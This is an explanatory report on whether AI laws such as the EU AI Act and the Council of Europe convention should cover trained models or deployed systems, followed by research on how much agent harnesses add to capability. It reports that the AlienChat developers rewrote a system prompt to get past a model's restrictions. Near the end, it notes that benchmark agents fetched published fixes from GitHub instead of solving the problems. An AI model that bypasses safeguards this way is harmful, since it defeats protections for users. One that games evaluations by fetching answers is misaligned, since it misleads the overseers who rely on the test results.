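# Defining what an AI agreement covers: the trained model or the deployed system

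## What a scope clause does, and one case to test it on

A scope clause is the part of a law or treaty that defines what it covers. Drafters of rules on artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly chosen between covering the AI model and covering the AI system. The model consists of the numbers a computer learns in training and the design needed to run them. The system is a model plus the software around it, such as a chat page, a document search or a connection to machinery. The choice matters because engineers can make a system much more capable by connecting an unchanged model to new tools and data. If the duties depend only on the model, they may not increase when the system becomes more capable. But if they depend on the system, the law has to cover a very large number of products, most of them harmless.

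Two existing instruments show the choice between covering the trained model and covering the deployed system. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for supplying and using AI systems in the EU and separate rules for supplying general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), its rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

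The other instrument is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), a treaty in which states promise to keep activities throughout the lifecycle of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Twenty states and the EU had signed it by October 2026. But Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, showed only one ratification, the EU's, and no date of entry into force.

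### The parts of a scope clause

A scope clause has four parts, although drafters often spread them over several articles: the covered object, whose presence makes the duties apply; the trigger, which sets when the duties begin; the people or bodies responsible; and the exclusions.

Article 2 of the AI Act, as amended, covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The amended text appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke. *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that the Act covers only general-purpose models as models, though a system built on a narrower model may still be covered as a system. A model that only sorts X-ray images, for example, is not covered in its own right. The convention instead covers activities within the lifecycle of AI systems,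 from design to retirement, if they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A trigger can be a threshold, a market event or a use, and the AI Act includes all three. The main one is "placing on the market", which means making a system or a general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time. A company outside the EU also has duties if people in the EU use the output of its AI system. The threshold concerns training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As RTR sets out, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider takes on further duties. A developer can work out training compute before release, and the figure does not depend on what customers do later. A market event is easy to date but leaves out much of what a company keeps in-house.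 A use is closest to the harm, but a regulator may learn of it only afterwards.

The AI Act places most responsibility on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional purposes. The convention instead places its obligations on states. Each state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, and must declare how it will deal with other private actors. The declarations in Overheid.nl's database already differ. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so by implementing the AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

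The scope clauses in both instruments exclude defence and most research on systems that nobody outside the laboratory can use yet. An exclusion's object need not match that of the main rule. In the AI Act, the exclusion for scientific research mentions both AI systems and AI models, while the exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes mentions only AI systems.

### How the choice of object moves the duties

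Suppose a developer finishes training a general-purpose model in January 2027 and publishes it in the EU in March. In June a furniture retailer, which had no part in the training, uses the model to build a chatbot for its customers.

If the law covered only models, the developer alone would have duties, however the retailer used the model. Those duties would begin in March. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, the duties for general-purpose models apply once the provider has placed the model on the market. For an ordinary general-purpose model, those duties are to document the model and provide information about it.

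If the law covered only systems, nobody would have duties until June, when the retailer would take them on. Smuha's commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, gives chatbots as an example of systems covered by Article 50's transparency rules, because people may mistake a chatbot for a human. Those rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's note *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

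The actual Act has both sets of rules, so the developer has duties for the model and the company that built the chatbot has duties for the chatbot. If the developer had built the chatbot itself, it would have both sets of duties.

Under the convention, development work on a system that is not yet available for use is normally exempt, so the January training run would at first fall outside it. But the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) records the drafters' intention that a system that comes out of exempt research should in principle comply once it is available, including in its design and development. The January work could therefore be examined later in the year, after the chatbot had opened to customers.

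Real disputes have depended on the same choice. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a review of how laws, standards and research papers use the two terms, describes one from China. A court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that components added at the system level had elicited the material.

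An Italian case from 2023 shows the opposite problem. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the model behind it, and OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures. The ban and the remedy both applied to the service, but Sun and colleagues observe that the personal data may already have been embedded in the model, and new disclosures could not remove it.

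### A model alone, and a model inside other software

The numbers that a model acquires in training are its weights. During training a computer compares the model's predictions with enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights, a little at a time, until the predictions improve. Afterwards the weights stay fixed unless somebody trains the model further. The architecture is the specification of the calculations in which a computer uses the weights, and weights and architecture together make up the model. In symbols, a language model computes

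y = f(x; θ),

where x is the text that goes in, θ stands for the weights, and y is a set of probabilities for the next fragment of text. A small program picks a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to x and runs the calculation again. Repeated some hundreds of times, this yields an answer.

Suppose an office worker types, "Which of our supplier contracts run out before April? Ask those suppliers for new quotes." If the model is connected only to a text box, it can produce only text, so no supplier receives a letter. It might answer with a well-written letter template and advice on where companies usually keep their contracts. It might also make up supplier names, since the company's contracts were not in the training data and are not in x.

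Now put the same model inside scaffolding, which is software that plans steps, calls tools, stores memory and feeds results back to the model. (Engineers also use the word harness.) A tool is any function outside the model that the scaffolding can run, such as a search engine, a calculator or an email program. The request then takes a different course:

1. The scaffolding places a list of the available tools, with instructions for using them, in front of the worker's request and runs the model on the whole text.
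2. The model's output is a short line in a fixed format, naming the document search and the words to search for.
3. The scaffolding recognises the format, runs the search over the company's files and adds the matching passages to the model's input. This technique is retrieval.
4. The model runs again on the longer input. Its output now contains the names of three suppliers and three further lines in the fixed format, each naming the email program, an address and a message.
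5. The scaffolding sends the messages, adds a confirmation to the input and runs the model a last time, which produces a short report for the worker.

A system is an agent if it works in such a loop, with the model's output determining the next step and little human direction between steps. Three suppliers have received letters, but θ has not changed. The differences are in x, which now contains the tool list and the contracts, and in what other software does with y.

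Sun and colleagues draw the legal line in the same place. They criticise a 2022 framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation whose definitions many AI laws follow, for describing a model as able to interact with its environment. In their counterexample, a game-playing program, the model supplies probabilities for the possible moves and the system around it makes the move, so the capacity to act belongs to the system. The model still matters, because a much weaker one with the same tools may fail as early as step 2, with output that does not follow the format or useless search words. The worker's result therefore depends on both the model and the system around it, and how much comes from outside the weights has to be measured.

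An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and any further components such as tools, memory and filters. The EU AI Act's recital gives a user interface as its example of a component that turns a model into a system, so the bare text box in the first version of the story would probably be enough to make the model a system. Some components, such as small sets of extra weights that an engineer adds after training, are harder to classify as part of the model or as one of the system's other components.

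### The test case

Applying each definition to the same imaginary model allows a fair comparison. A developer trains a general-purpose model and releases it on the EU market as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Nobody ever trains it again. Integrators (companies that build systems on a model, often someone else's) then use it in four ways.

(a) A software firm puts the model behind a chat page. People type questions and read the answers.

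(b) The firm adds retrieval over a business customer's documents. Answers can now draw on contracts, reports and correspondence that were not in any training data.

(c) The firm turns the product into an agent with software tools. It can run code, change records in a database and send messages. An employee sets the task at the start and looks at the result at the end.

(d) A defence contractor that has no dealings with the software firm or the developer downloads the same weights and connects the model to sensor feeds and to an interface for assigning tasks to drones. The resulting system is for armed forces only.

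Step (d) needs no further technical detail, because the legal comparison requires only that the model's output can now influence what military equipment does.

In this case, the model stays the same and only its integration changes, meaning how it is connected to data, software or equipment without being retrained. The weight file at step (d) is identical to the one at step (a), which anyone holding both copies could confirm by comparing their checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. The architecture and training compute are also the same. Real integrators often do some retraining as well, and laws may contain special rules for that. Leaving it out shows what a definition achieves when integration is the only change.

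The case deliberately uses open weights, which make it harder. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can see at least part of what customers do with it and can cut them off. Publishing the weights gives up that control, and in this case the developer may never learn that the contractor exists. Any duty that depends on knowing about step (d) would have to fall on the contractor or on a state.

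For each definition, the question is at which of the four steps, if any, the legal position changes. A step may create a new covered object, move an existing one into a stricter category, or give duties to somebody who had none. At step (d), an exclusion for defence may also remove the contractor's system from a definition that would otherwise include it. The definition and the exclusion therefore have to be assessed separately. Deleting the exclusion would bring the system in only if the definition is wide enough to include it. In that case the drafters already have a definition that would work, but governments would still have to agree to apply it to their armed forces.

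## Where the model ends and the system begins

The test case treats retrieval, tools and sensor feeds as additions to an unchanged model. A lawyer can do that only with a definition of where the model ends, and the EU AI Act does not provide one. Article 3 defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but Sun and colleagues point out that the Act never defines "AI model", even though the second definition uses the term.

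Recital 97 of the EU AI Act comes closest to drawing a line between model and system. The European Commission quotes it in its published answers to questions about the Act. It describes models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own" without further components such as a user interface. The Commission therefore treats most AI agents as systems that contain a general-purpose model, since agents usually have some form of interface. The recital establishes that a system needs more than a model, but it doesn't limit what counts as part of a model. It leaves open whether a safety filter or a store of memories that comes with a model is part of the model.

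Sharkey and others, in a 2024 paper cited by Sun and colleagues, reject even the minimum and say a model can be a system with nothing added. Sun and colleagues side with the recital, arguing that a model by itself neither receives anything from its surroundings nor changes anything in them.

### How the word "model" changed its meaning

The distinction is difficult partly because "model" used to mean something narrower. Sun and colleagues trace most legal and technical definitions to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and to the OECD papers that borrowed from it.

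Russell and Norvig describe AI in terms of agents, which receive information through sensors, act through actuators such as motors, and have a computing device that runs a program. The agent function specifies mathematically which action follows any sequence of inputs, and the agent program is the software that implements it. A model, in their book, is knowledge about how the world works, which some agents use to estimate what they cannot observe. Sun and colleagues give the example of food decaying in a closed fridge. An agent with a suitable model can predict that the food has gone off, and another part of the program decides what to do.

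In symbols, if s is the state of the world and a is an action, a model in this older sense predicts the next state:

s′ = m(s, a).

Choosing the action is a separate calculation, a = π(s).

An expert group at the OECD adopted this scheme in its 2019 paper *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* and renamed some of its parts. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* explains that an AI system in this scheme has sensors that collect data, an "operational logic" that turns the data into a recommendation, prediction or decision, and actuators that change the environment. The sensors and actuators can be people. In a credit-scoring system, the actuator might be the bank employee who refuses the loan. The operational logic is almost exactly Russell and Norvig's agent function. The model was still an "actionable representation" of the environment, but the group now assumed that every AI system had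 one.

The OECD (2022) defined the AI model separately in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*. The text still treated a model as a representation, but to simplify the accompanying diagram, the drafters merged several boxes and replaced the label "operational logic" with "AI model". The diagram now showed inputs running from the environment straight into the model and outputs running straight out. Sun and colleagues regard the text and the diagram as inconsistent. In their example, a recommendation service contains a model of what each user likes, but other software collects the live data and applies business rules such as paid promotions. The diagram has no clear place for that software. The text does cover such software, using the example of Google Photos, where a search by date runs on ordinary software and only a search for a concept such as "flowers" needs a recognition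 model.

By 2024 the older meaning no longer covered many of the systems engineers were building. In model-free reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. It learns π but never m, so in the 2019 sense it has no model. The OECD (2024) published a memorandum explaining the revised definition of an AI system that its member countries had approved in November 2023. In the passages that Sun and colleagues quote, the OECD describes a model as a core component that a system uses to derive outputs from inputs, and counts π as a model too. It also repeats an older definition of a model as a representation, and acknowledges that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist".

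Sun and colleagues blame the OECD for compounding the confusion. Their criticism is fair when applied to the diagrams, but developers had already changed how they used the word "model". Language models got their name because their architecture came from research on modelling language, and after its first stage of training, GPT-3 could reasonably be called a model of the text it had learned from. Further training made it a less faithful model of that text, since it produced less offensive language than the text contained, but people still considered it just as much a model.

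The wider meaning still creates a problem for legislators. Models and systems both turn inputs into outputs, so a law that gives separate duties to model providers and system providers needs another way to distinguish them. The OECD did not try to provide one, and it deliberately left liability out of the memorandum. The OECD's wording has nevertheless spread into texts that do assign duties. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the revised OECD version, and the Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, a glossary of technical concepts, contains the OECD's explanation of inputs word for word.

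### A line based on training

Sun and colleagues looked for a better definition in academic papers and in more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 896 papers by searching three databases for words such as "definition" close to "AI model" or "AI system", and kept 37 after screening. They counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of AI models. The counts are rough, because a definition that turned up in both searches was counted twice, and the academic search covered only papers in English. Even so, lawmakers have clearly had far more definitions of systems to draw on than definitions of models.

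Sun and colleagues drew their criteria for a good definition from work on legal drafting and technical standards. A non-specialist should be able to apply the definition from the text alone. It should also depend on features that can be observed or documented, match how engineers use the words, and survive changes in technology. No single wording met all of these criteria, so they wrote a conceptual and an operational definition of both "model" and "system". The broad conceptual definition of a model is a computational construct that makes inferences and forms the reasoning or knowledge core of a system. The operational definitions, which they intend regulators to apply, draw the line used in the test case. A model is its trained parameters (the weights) and architecture, and a system also includes the interface, any other components and the configuration that connects them.

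The operational versions apply only to neural networks. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes them less durable, which is a drawback by their own criteria.

Sun and colleagues based their definition of a model on three conditions from the OECD's 2024 wording. The element had to be a core component in making inferences, its parameters had to change during training, and they usually had to stay fixed after deployment. Sun and colleagues reduced these to two conditions, that the element is a component of the system and that it consists of trained parameters. They added the architecture because weights are useless without a specification of how to calculate with them. To count models, they treat several trained parts as a single model if the parts work together to produce one inference and are not usable for it separately.

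The table applies this to the parts of a typical language-model product.

| Element | What it is | Trained weights? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Yes | Model |
| Architecture | The exact specification of the calculations | No, but the weights need it | Model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the user's text | No | System |
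| Retrieval database | Documents that the product can search | No | System, if built into the product |
| Temperature setting | A number that controls how varied the output is | No | System |
| Rule-based filter | For example, a list of banned words | No | System |
| Trained filter | A classifier that checks inputs or outputs | Yes | Model in some cases |
| LoRA adapter | A small set of extra weights attached to a finished model | Yes | Model |
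| Mixture of experts | A network with several alternative blocks of weights | Yes | One model |

In the formula y = f(x; θ), the system prompt and any retrieved documents belong to x, so they leave the weights, θ, alone.

Temperature is a setting that affects how a product uses the model's results. The model calculates a score, z, for each possible next fragment of text. The software divides these scores by the temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities, so a fragment's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). If two fragments have scores of 2 and 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second when T is 1, and about 7.4 times as likely when T is 0.5. An integrator can change the temperature at any time without training the model.

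LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to train a model further. An engineer freezes a table of weights, W, and trains two much smaller tables, A and B, whose product the software adds to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter holds only 65,536, or about 0.4% of the number in W. An engineer can save the adapter as a separate file and attach it to any copy of the original model. Sun and colleagues still count it as part of the model because it consists of trained weights, adjusts the model's other weights and does nothing on its own. A long system prompt might change the product's behaviour just as much, but it would count as part of the system.

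In a mixture of experts, some layers of the network contain several parallel blocks, the "experts", and a trained router sends each fragment of text to a few of them. The whole network counts as one model, though it looks more like a collection, because the experts and the router produce one inference together and their designers do not intend them to operate separately.

Under this definition, everything the integrators add in the test case is outside the model. The documents in step (b), the tool list in step (c) and the sensor feeds in step (d) reach the model as input, and the tools and drones respond to its output. The system changes at each of these steps, because the definition of a system includes its configuration. This assumes that nobody trains the model further. If the defence contractor had attached even a small adapter, it would have changed the model too.

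### Where the line is hard to apply

Trained filters are the hardest entry in the table to classify. Many filters are small neural networks trained to recognise dangerous requests or unsuitable answers. Sun and colleagues say that such a filter can belong to an AI model in some cases, but they later describe output filters and guardrails as system-level components. Their rule for counting models suggests a way to reconcile the two statements. A trained filter can usually judge text without help from the main model, so it is a second model within the same system. An integrator who removes it changes the system but not the main model.

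Some agents keep a memory by saving notes at the end of one task and reading them at the start of the next. The notes are text, so they belong to the system. After six months, an agent with good notes may handle a company's accounts much better than a fresh copy would, although its weights have not changed. An engineer might get a similar improvement by training the model on the same notes, but that would change the model. The line between model and system therefore depends on where the new information is stored, even when the user could not tell the difference.

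In continual learning, the weights change while the product is in use. The OECD's 2022 framework separates models that stay as they were built from two kinds that keep learning. One kind learns by acting, like a robot arm that practises picking up a cup. The other learns from a stream of data it cannot influence, such as share prices. Sun and colleagues dropped the condition that weights usually stay fixed, so under their definition the updated weights still count as part of a model. But if a hospital and a bank install identical copies in January and both keep learning, by March there are two different models, and the original developer has tested neither. Laws have their own thresholds for whether either is legally a new model.

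It is also unclear where the system ends. Sun and colleagues leave open whether an agent's tools, or the documents it searches, are part of the system. In the office example, the email program was there before the agent, and the staff also use it. At step (d), a broad reading would include the drones in the AI system, while a narrow one would stop at the interface for assigning tasks. Under a law that covers systems, the reading chosen determines how much equipment an inspector may examine.

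Companies also sell packages that they call models but that contain much more than a model. The documents they publish with new releases reflect this. Sun and colleagues found that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 in 2020 but a "system card" for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic made the same switch between Claude 3.5 in 2024 and Claude 3.7 in 2025. Google DeepMind kept the old name for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, although that model card covers "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". Companies can call their documents what they like, so the titles are weak evidence about the law, but they are better evidence that the developers' own safety work now extends beyond the weights.

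Sun and colleagues argue that a company should have a model provider's duties however it packages the model, including when it sells the model with filters and a system prompt. They also support a proposal that providers should state in their documentation where they consider their model to end. EU rules already let providers meet duties for a model by working on the system around it. The code of practice for general-purpose models lists input and output filtering and staged access among the ways to reduce a model's risks.

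This works less well for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can run them without the developer's filters. The contractor at step (d) would have only the safety behaviour trained into the weights, whatever other protections the developer's card described.

### Four disputes that crossed the line

A Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene material. According to the original judgment, they had connected the application to a language model from abroad and rewritten the system prompt to get past the model's restrictions. Police experts examined 12,495 passages of chat from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 as obscene. The case ended on 3 December 2026, when the appeal court in Shanghai changed the charge to producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit and left the sentences at four years and 18 months, according to *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判*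 (2026), a report in the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报).

The defendants argued that the model could already produce such text and that they had only given people access to it. According to Sun and colleagues, the first court accepted that the question was why the application produced such text so regularly, and it attributed this to the system prompt, the safety settings and the design of the conversations. Sun and colleagues' definition places all of these outside the model. The line between model and system can therefore separate an ability already in the weights from the choices that bring it out.

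A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, took a similar view of a chatbot that also generated images. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in China's Legal Daily, quotes the judge as saying that a generative model is not in itself a criminal tool. The users had chosen characters and typed the instructions, but the court held that they did so within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. The judge nevertheless described the defendants as having "trained" the model to produce obscene material. The newspaper lists their methods as rewriting system prompts, configuring characters and adding an image function, none of which need involve training in the technical sense. A law that relied on the everyday meaning of "training" could easily count such changes to the system as changes to the model.

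The Italian ChatGPT case concerned the model's training data, but the regulator's order applied to the service. Sun and colleagues would assign a dispute about training data to the model, because the data shaped its weights. They would assign a dispute to the system if it concerned data that a product looks up while running. OpenAI supplied both the model and the service, so the regulator had the right company. If another firm had run the chatbot, the regulator might have had the wrong one, because that firm could have added privacy notices or closed the service but could not have removed anybody's data from weights that OpenAI had trained. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI never publicly clarified whether it had removed or isolated the data itself.

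The American company Clearview AI sells face recognition. Its model turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the rest of the system compares that list with stored embeddings to find a match. By 2024 its database held more than 50 billion facial images taken from public websites. In 2022 the company settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. The settlement barred it from giving most private organisations in the United States access to the database, and barred all access in Illinois for five years. It did not restrict the recognition algorithm, which Clearview could keep selling without the database. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia instead treated the embeddings as biometric data about identifiable people and banned the service.

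Sun and colleagues attribute these different results mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is limited evidence about definitions. But it shows how much a model's use can depend on what is connected to it. Without a database, the algorithm can compare two photographs but cannot identify a stranger. A buyer with a large collection of labelled photographs could restore that ability without changing the model's weights.

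In all these disputes, the boundary between model and system was useful to the extent that it identified who could have prevented the harm or could still put it right. Sun and colleagues take the same practical view. They expect their definitions to work for at least five to ten years, but they write that the boundary "should be revised or abandoned" if it stops matching real differences in control or responsibility. Open weights already make it less useful. The contractor at step (d) controls the whole system and could also retrain the model, so a regulator can use the boundary to identify who made each part but not who now controls it.

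Sun and colleagues also advise legislators against stretching the word "model" to cover whatever they want to regulate. If a technical definition is too narrow for a law's purpose, drafters should explicitly extend the law's scope or invent a new term. Legislators who want duties to grow when somebody gives a model new tools would therefore have to write the tools into the scope clause.

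## How much capability comes from outside the weights

A law covers many more products if its scope clause includes tools, so legislators need to know how much capability tools add. Researchers measure this by keeping a model's weights unchanged, varying the system around it, and comparing its scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks marked the same way each time.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, separates variation in scores into four parts: the model, the harness, the interaction between the two, and chance differences between runs of the same test. An interaction occurs when a harness helps one model and hinders another. To isolate the harness's effect, the study keeps the tasks, model version, server software, time limit and random seeds the same.

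The gain from a model's setup also depends on the baseline. If a task requires finding and editing files, a model with no tools can't do it, so its whole score with tools counts as gain. A model that already has a command line can gain only what a better setup adds.

### Compute-equivalent gain

An early estimate, which policymakers took up, comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, including tools, better prompts and scaffolding. Ten extra points on a maths test may be worth more or less than ten on a quiz, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

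1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the same model's performance with the enhancement, p*.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example from Davidson and colleagues is LATS, a kind of scaffolding for agents. Given a programming problem, it has the model write several attempts, runs tests on them, feeds the failures back and continues from the most promising attempt. On the HumanEval programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed the larger GPT-4, which had only a few solved examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, so C′ was more than 10C and the compute-equivalent gain was more than 10. LATS required no retraining, but it used about 80 times as much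 computation for each problem. This extra computation recurs at every use, unlike the one-time computation needed to train a larger model.

Toolformer, a model that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, did better still. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, although it took about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train and GPT-3 took about 21 times as many (3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>). But its developers had trained it further to use the tools, with roughly 0.1% of the original compute, so its weights had changed. It showed no significant improvement on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

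Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, but that count mixes cases like LATS with cases like Toolformer. Davidson and colleagues worked only from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra training usually helps with many tasks, while an enhancement such as a calculator helps with few.

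The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for policymakers, leaves out part of that warning. It describes a review of 16 methods that generally required less than 1% of the original training compute. The report states that these methods improved "capabilities" about as much as using five times the training resources would, without limiting the figure to particular benchmarks.

The measure also omits cases in which the model's surroundings contribute most to capability, a gap that matters for scope clauses. A bare language model cannot play a video game or operate laboratory equipment, so no amount of training compute would let it match a model connected to the game or the equipment. With no C′ to estimate in such cases, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many kinds of scaffolding.

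In a later analysis, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues measured price instead of training compute. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models under different scaffolds and records accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold made a model about 100 times cheaper at the same accuracy. They estimate that general AI progress makes a given level of performance ten times cheaper each year, so this saving is equivalent to about two years of progress. After controlling for price and benchmark, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did.

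Their baseline was a general-purpose scaffold that already let the model write and run code, and they note that many scaffolds would look far better compared with a baseline without tools. But most of the alternatives were built for a particular benchmark and might not do as well on other tasks.

### Replacing one scaffold with another

Companies put a great deal of engineering into coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these products with the plainer scaffolds it uses in its own work in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Another, Triframe, has copies of the model propose several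 actions and other copies choose among them.

METR found no significant difference. It drew many random samples from its results to see how far chance might explain them. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. The systems differed in their prompts and some of their tools as well as in the basic loop. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) barely changed the time horizon. The test may have put the commercial products at some disadvantage, since people mostly use them interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

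In October, Liu and Han (2026) published a better-controlled test, *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that offers the model only a command line, and reran many of the same combinations with nothing changed. They used the 45 hardest usable problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. Changing the harness typically altered the result on 13% of the tasks, the same share as an ordinary rerun, while changing the model altered 26%.

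Liu and Han also compared pairs of harnesses running the same model on a larger set of 447 easier problems. In eight of twelve comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than five percentage points. But one Chinese model, Qwen3.8-27B, did eight to nine points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did better in OpenCode, where it solved 14 percentage points more of the hardest problems than in mini-SWE-agent.

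Liu and Han's rerun results cast doubt on some of the larger figures in earlier work. They cite one study in which the scores of five harnesses on a single model were up to 27.4 points apart. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so part of the spread came from how well each harness was connected. A company that installs an agent with a poor connection does lose capability, but that loss is weak evidence of the harness's quality.

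Other tasks produced much wider differences. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The table gives the percentage solved on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
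| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Claude Opus 5 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but 30 points lower in PI. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness could reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark. Each figure in the table comes from a single scored attempt at 63 tasks, so many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The fall from 57% to 30% is a difference of 17 tasks, which is hard to explain by chance.

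Li and colleagues read the records of matching runs to find out why. In 180 of 192 cases where something went wrong, the model started responding to the problem. The runs differed mostly in whether the harness reported the failure in a form the model could use. PI's command line has no default time limit, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks ended up waiting for a command that never finished. OpenHands stops a run when the same action fails several times. It stopped 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an incomplete edit instruction.

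*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of a harness help by adding components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. The tasks came from ProgramBench, which requires an agent to rebuild a whole program from scratch. With Qwen3.7-Max, structured tools for reading and editing files raised the score by 4.6 points, and helper agents with specialised jobs raised it by 5.9. Compressing the record of earlier work lowered it by 4.9, probably because the summary left out details the model needed later. All the components together raised the score from 42.9 to 50.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same pattern, with a total gain of 6.2 points.

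The components changed how the agents spent their effort. On one program, the agent in the minimal harness made 133 trial runs of the original and passed 25% of the tests. In the full harness, it made 43 trial runs and passed 68%.

These results suggest that the software firm in the test case could replace its agent's scaffolding with another competent product and see little change, although performance on some tasks might get much better or worse. The firm could not predict the effect from the model alone.

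### More computation at the time of use

Some gains come from letting a model calculate for longer. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or a scaffold can collect several answers and choose among them. Neither changes the weights or adds to the training compute counted toward the EU AI Act's threshold.

In an early example from Davidson and colleagues, a version of Google's PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better on some maths problems when prompted to reason step by step than a version with 540 billion weights did without that prompting. Both versions had trained on the same amount of text, so the compute-equivalent gain was about 540/62, or 9. The reasoning multiplied the computation for each answer by up to ten. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from the same technique with more recent models.

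*Refining Over Resampling* divides the gain in accuracy by the extra computation:

η = Δa / ΔC,

where Δa is the gain in accuracy points and ΔC the additional computation. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compares collecting more answers with having the model correct the answers it already has. Correction was most efficient for smaller models, which had more mistakes left to repair.

Spending more doesn't always improve results. GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in PI for $4.66 each, and 52% in DeepSeek Harness for $19.94. Liu and Han found that one model cost three to four times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. When they switched off written reasoning in a small Qwen model, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose two or three points, or about one task out of 45, in each of the other two harnesses.

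Counting computation at the time of use would therefore give a regulator a rough guide to capability at best, because the total would include computation from both an agent that works carefully through a problem and one that resends the same long history to the model at every step.

### When the surroundings supply the ability

In most of the comparisons above, the model had a command line or something similar in every version. Adding or removing a connection can make a much larger difference. Liu and Han found an example by accident. Their agents could use the internet in early runs, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published repair from the code-sharing site GitHub. Those runs were useless as a test of programming, so Liu and Han discarded them and cut the connection. However, a customer who only wanted the fault repaired would have been satisfied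 with the result.

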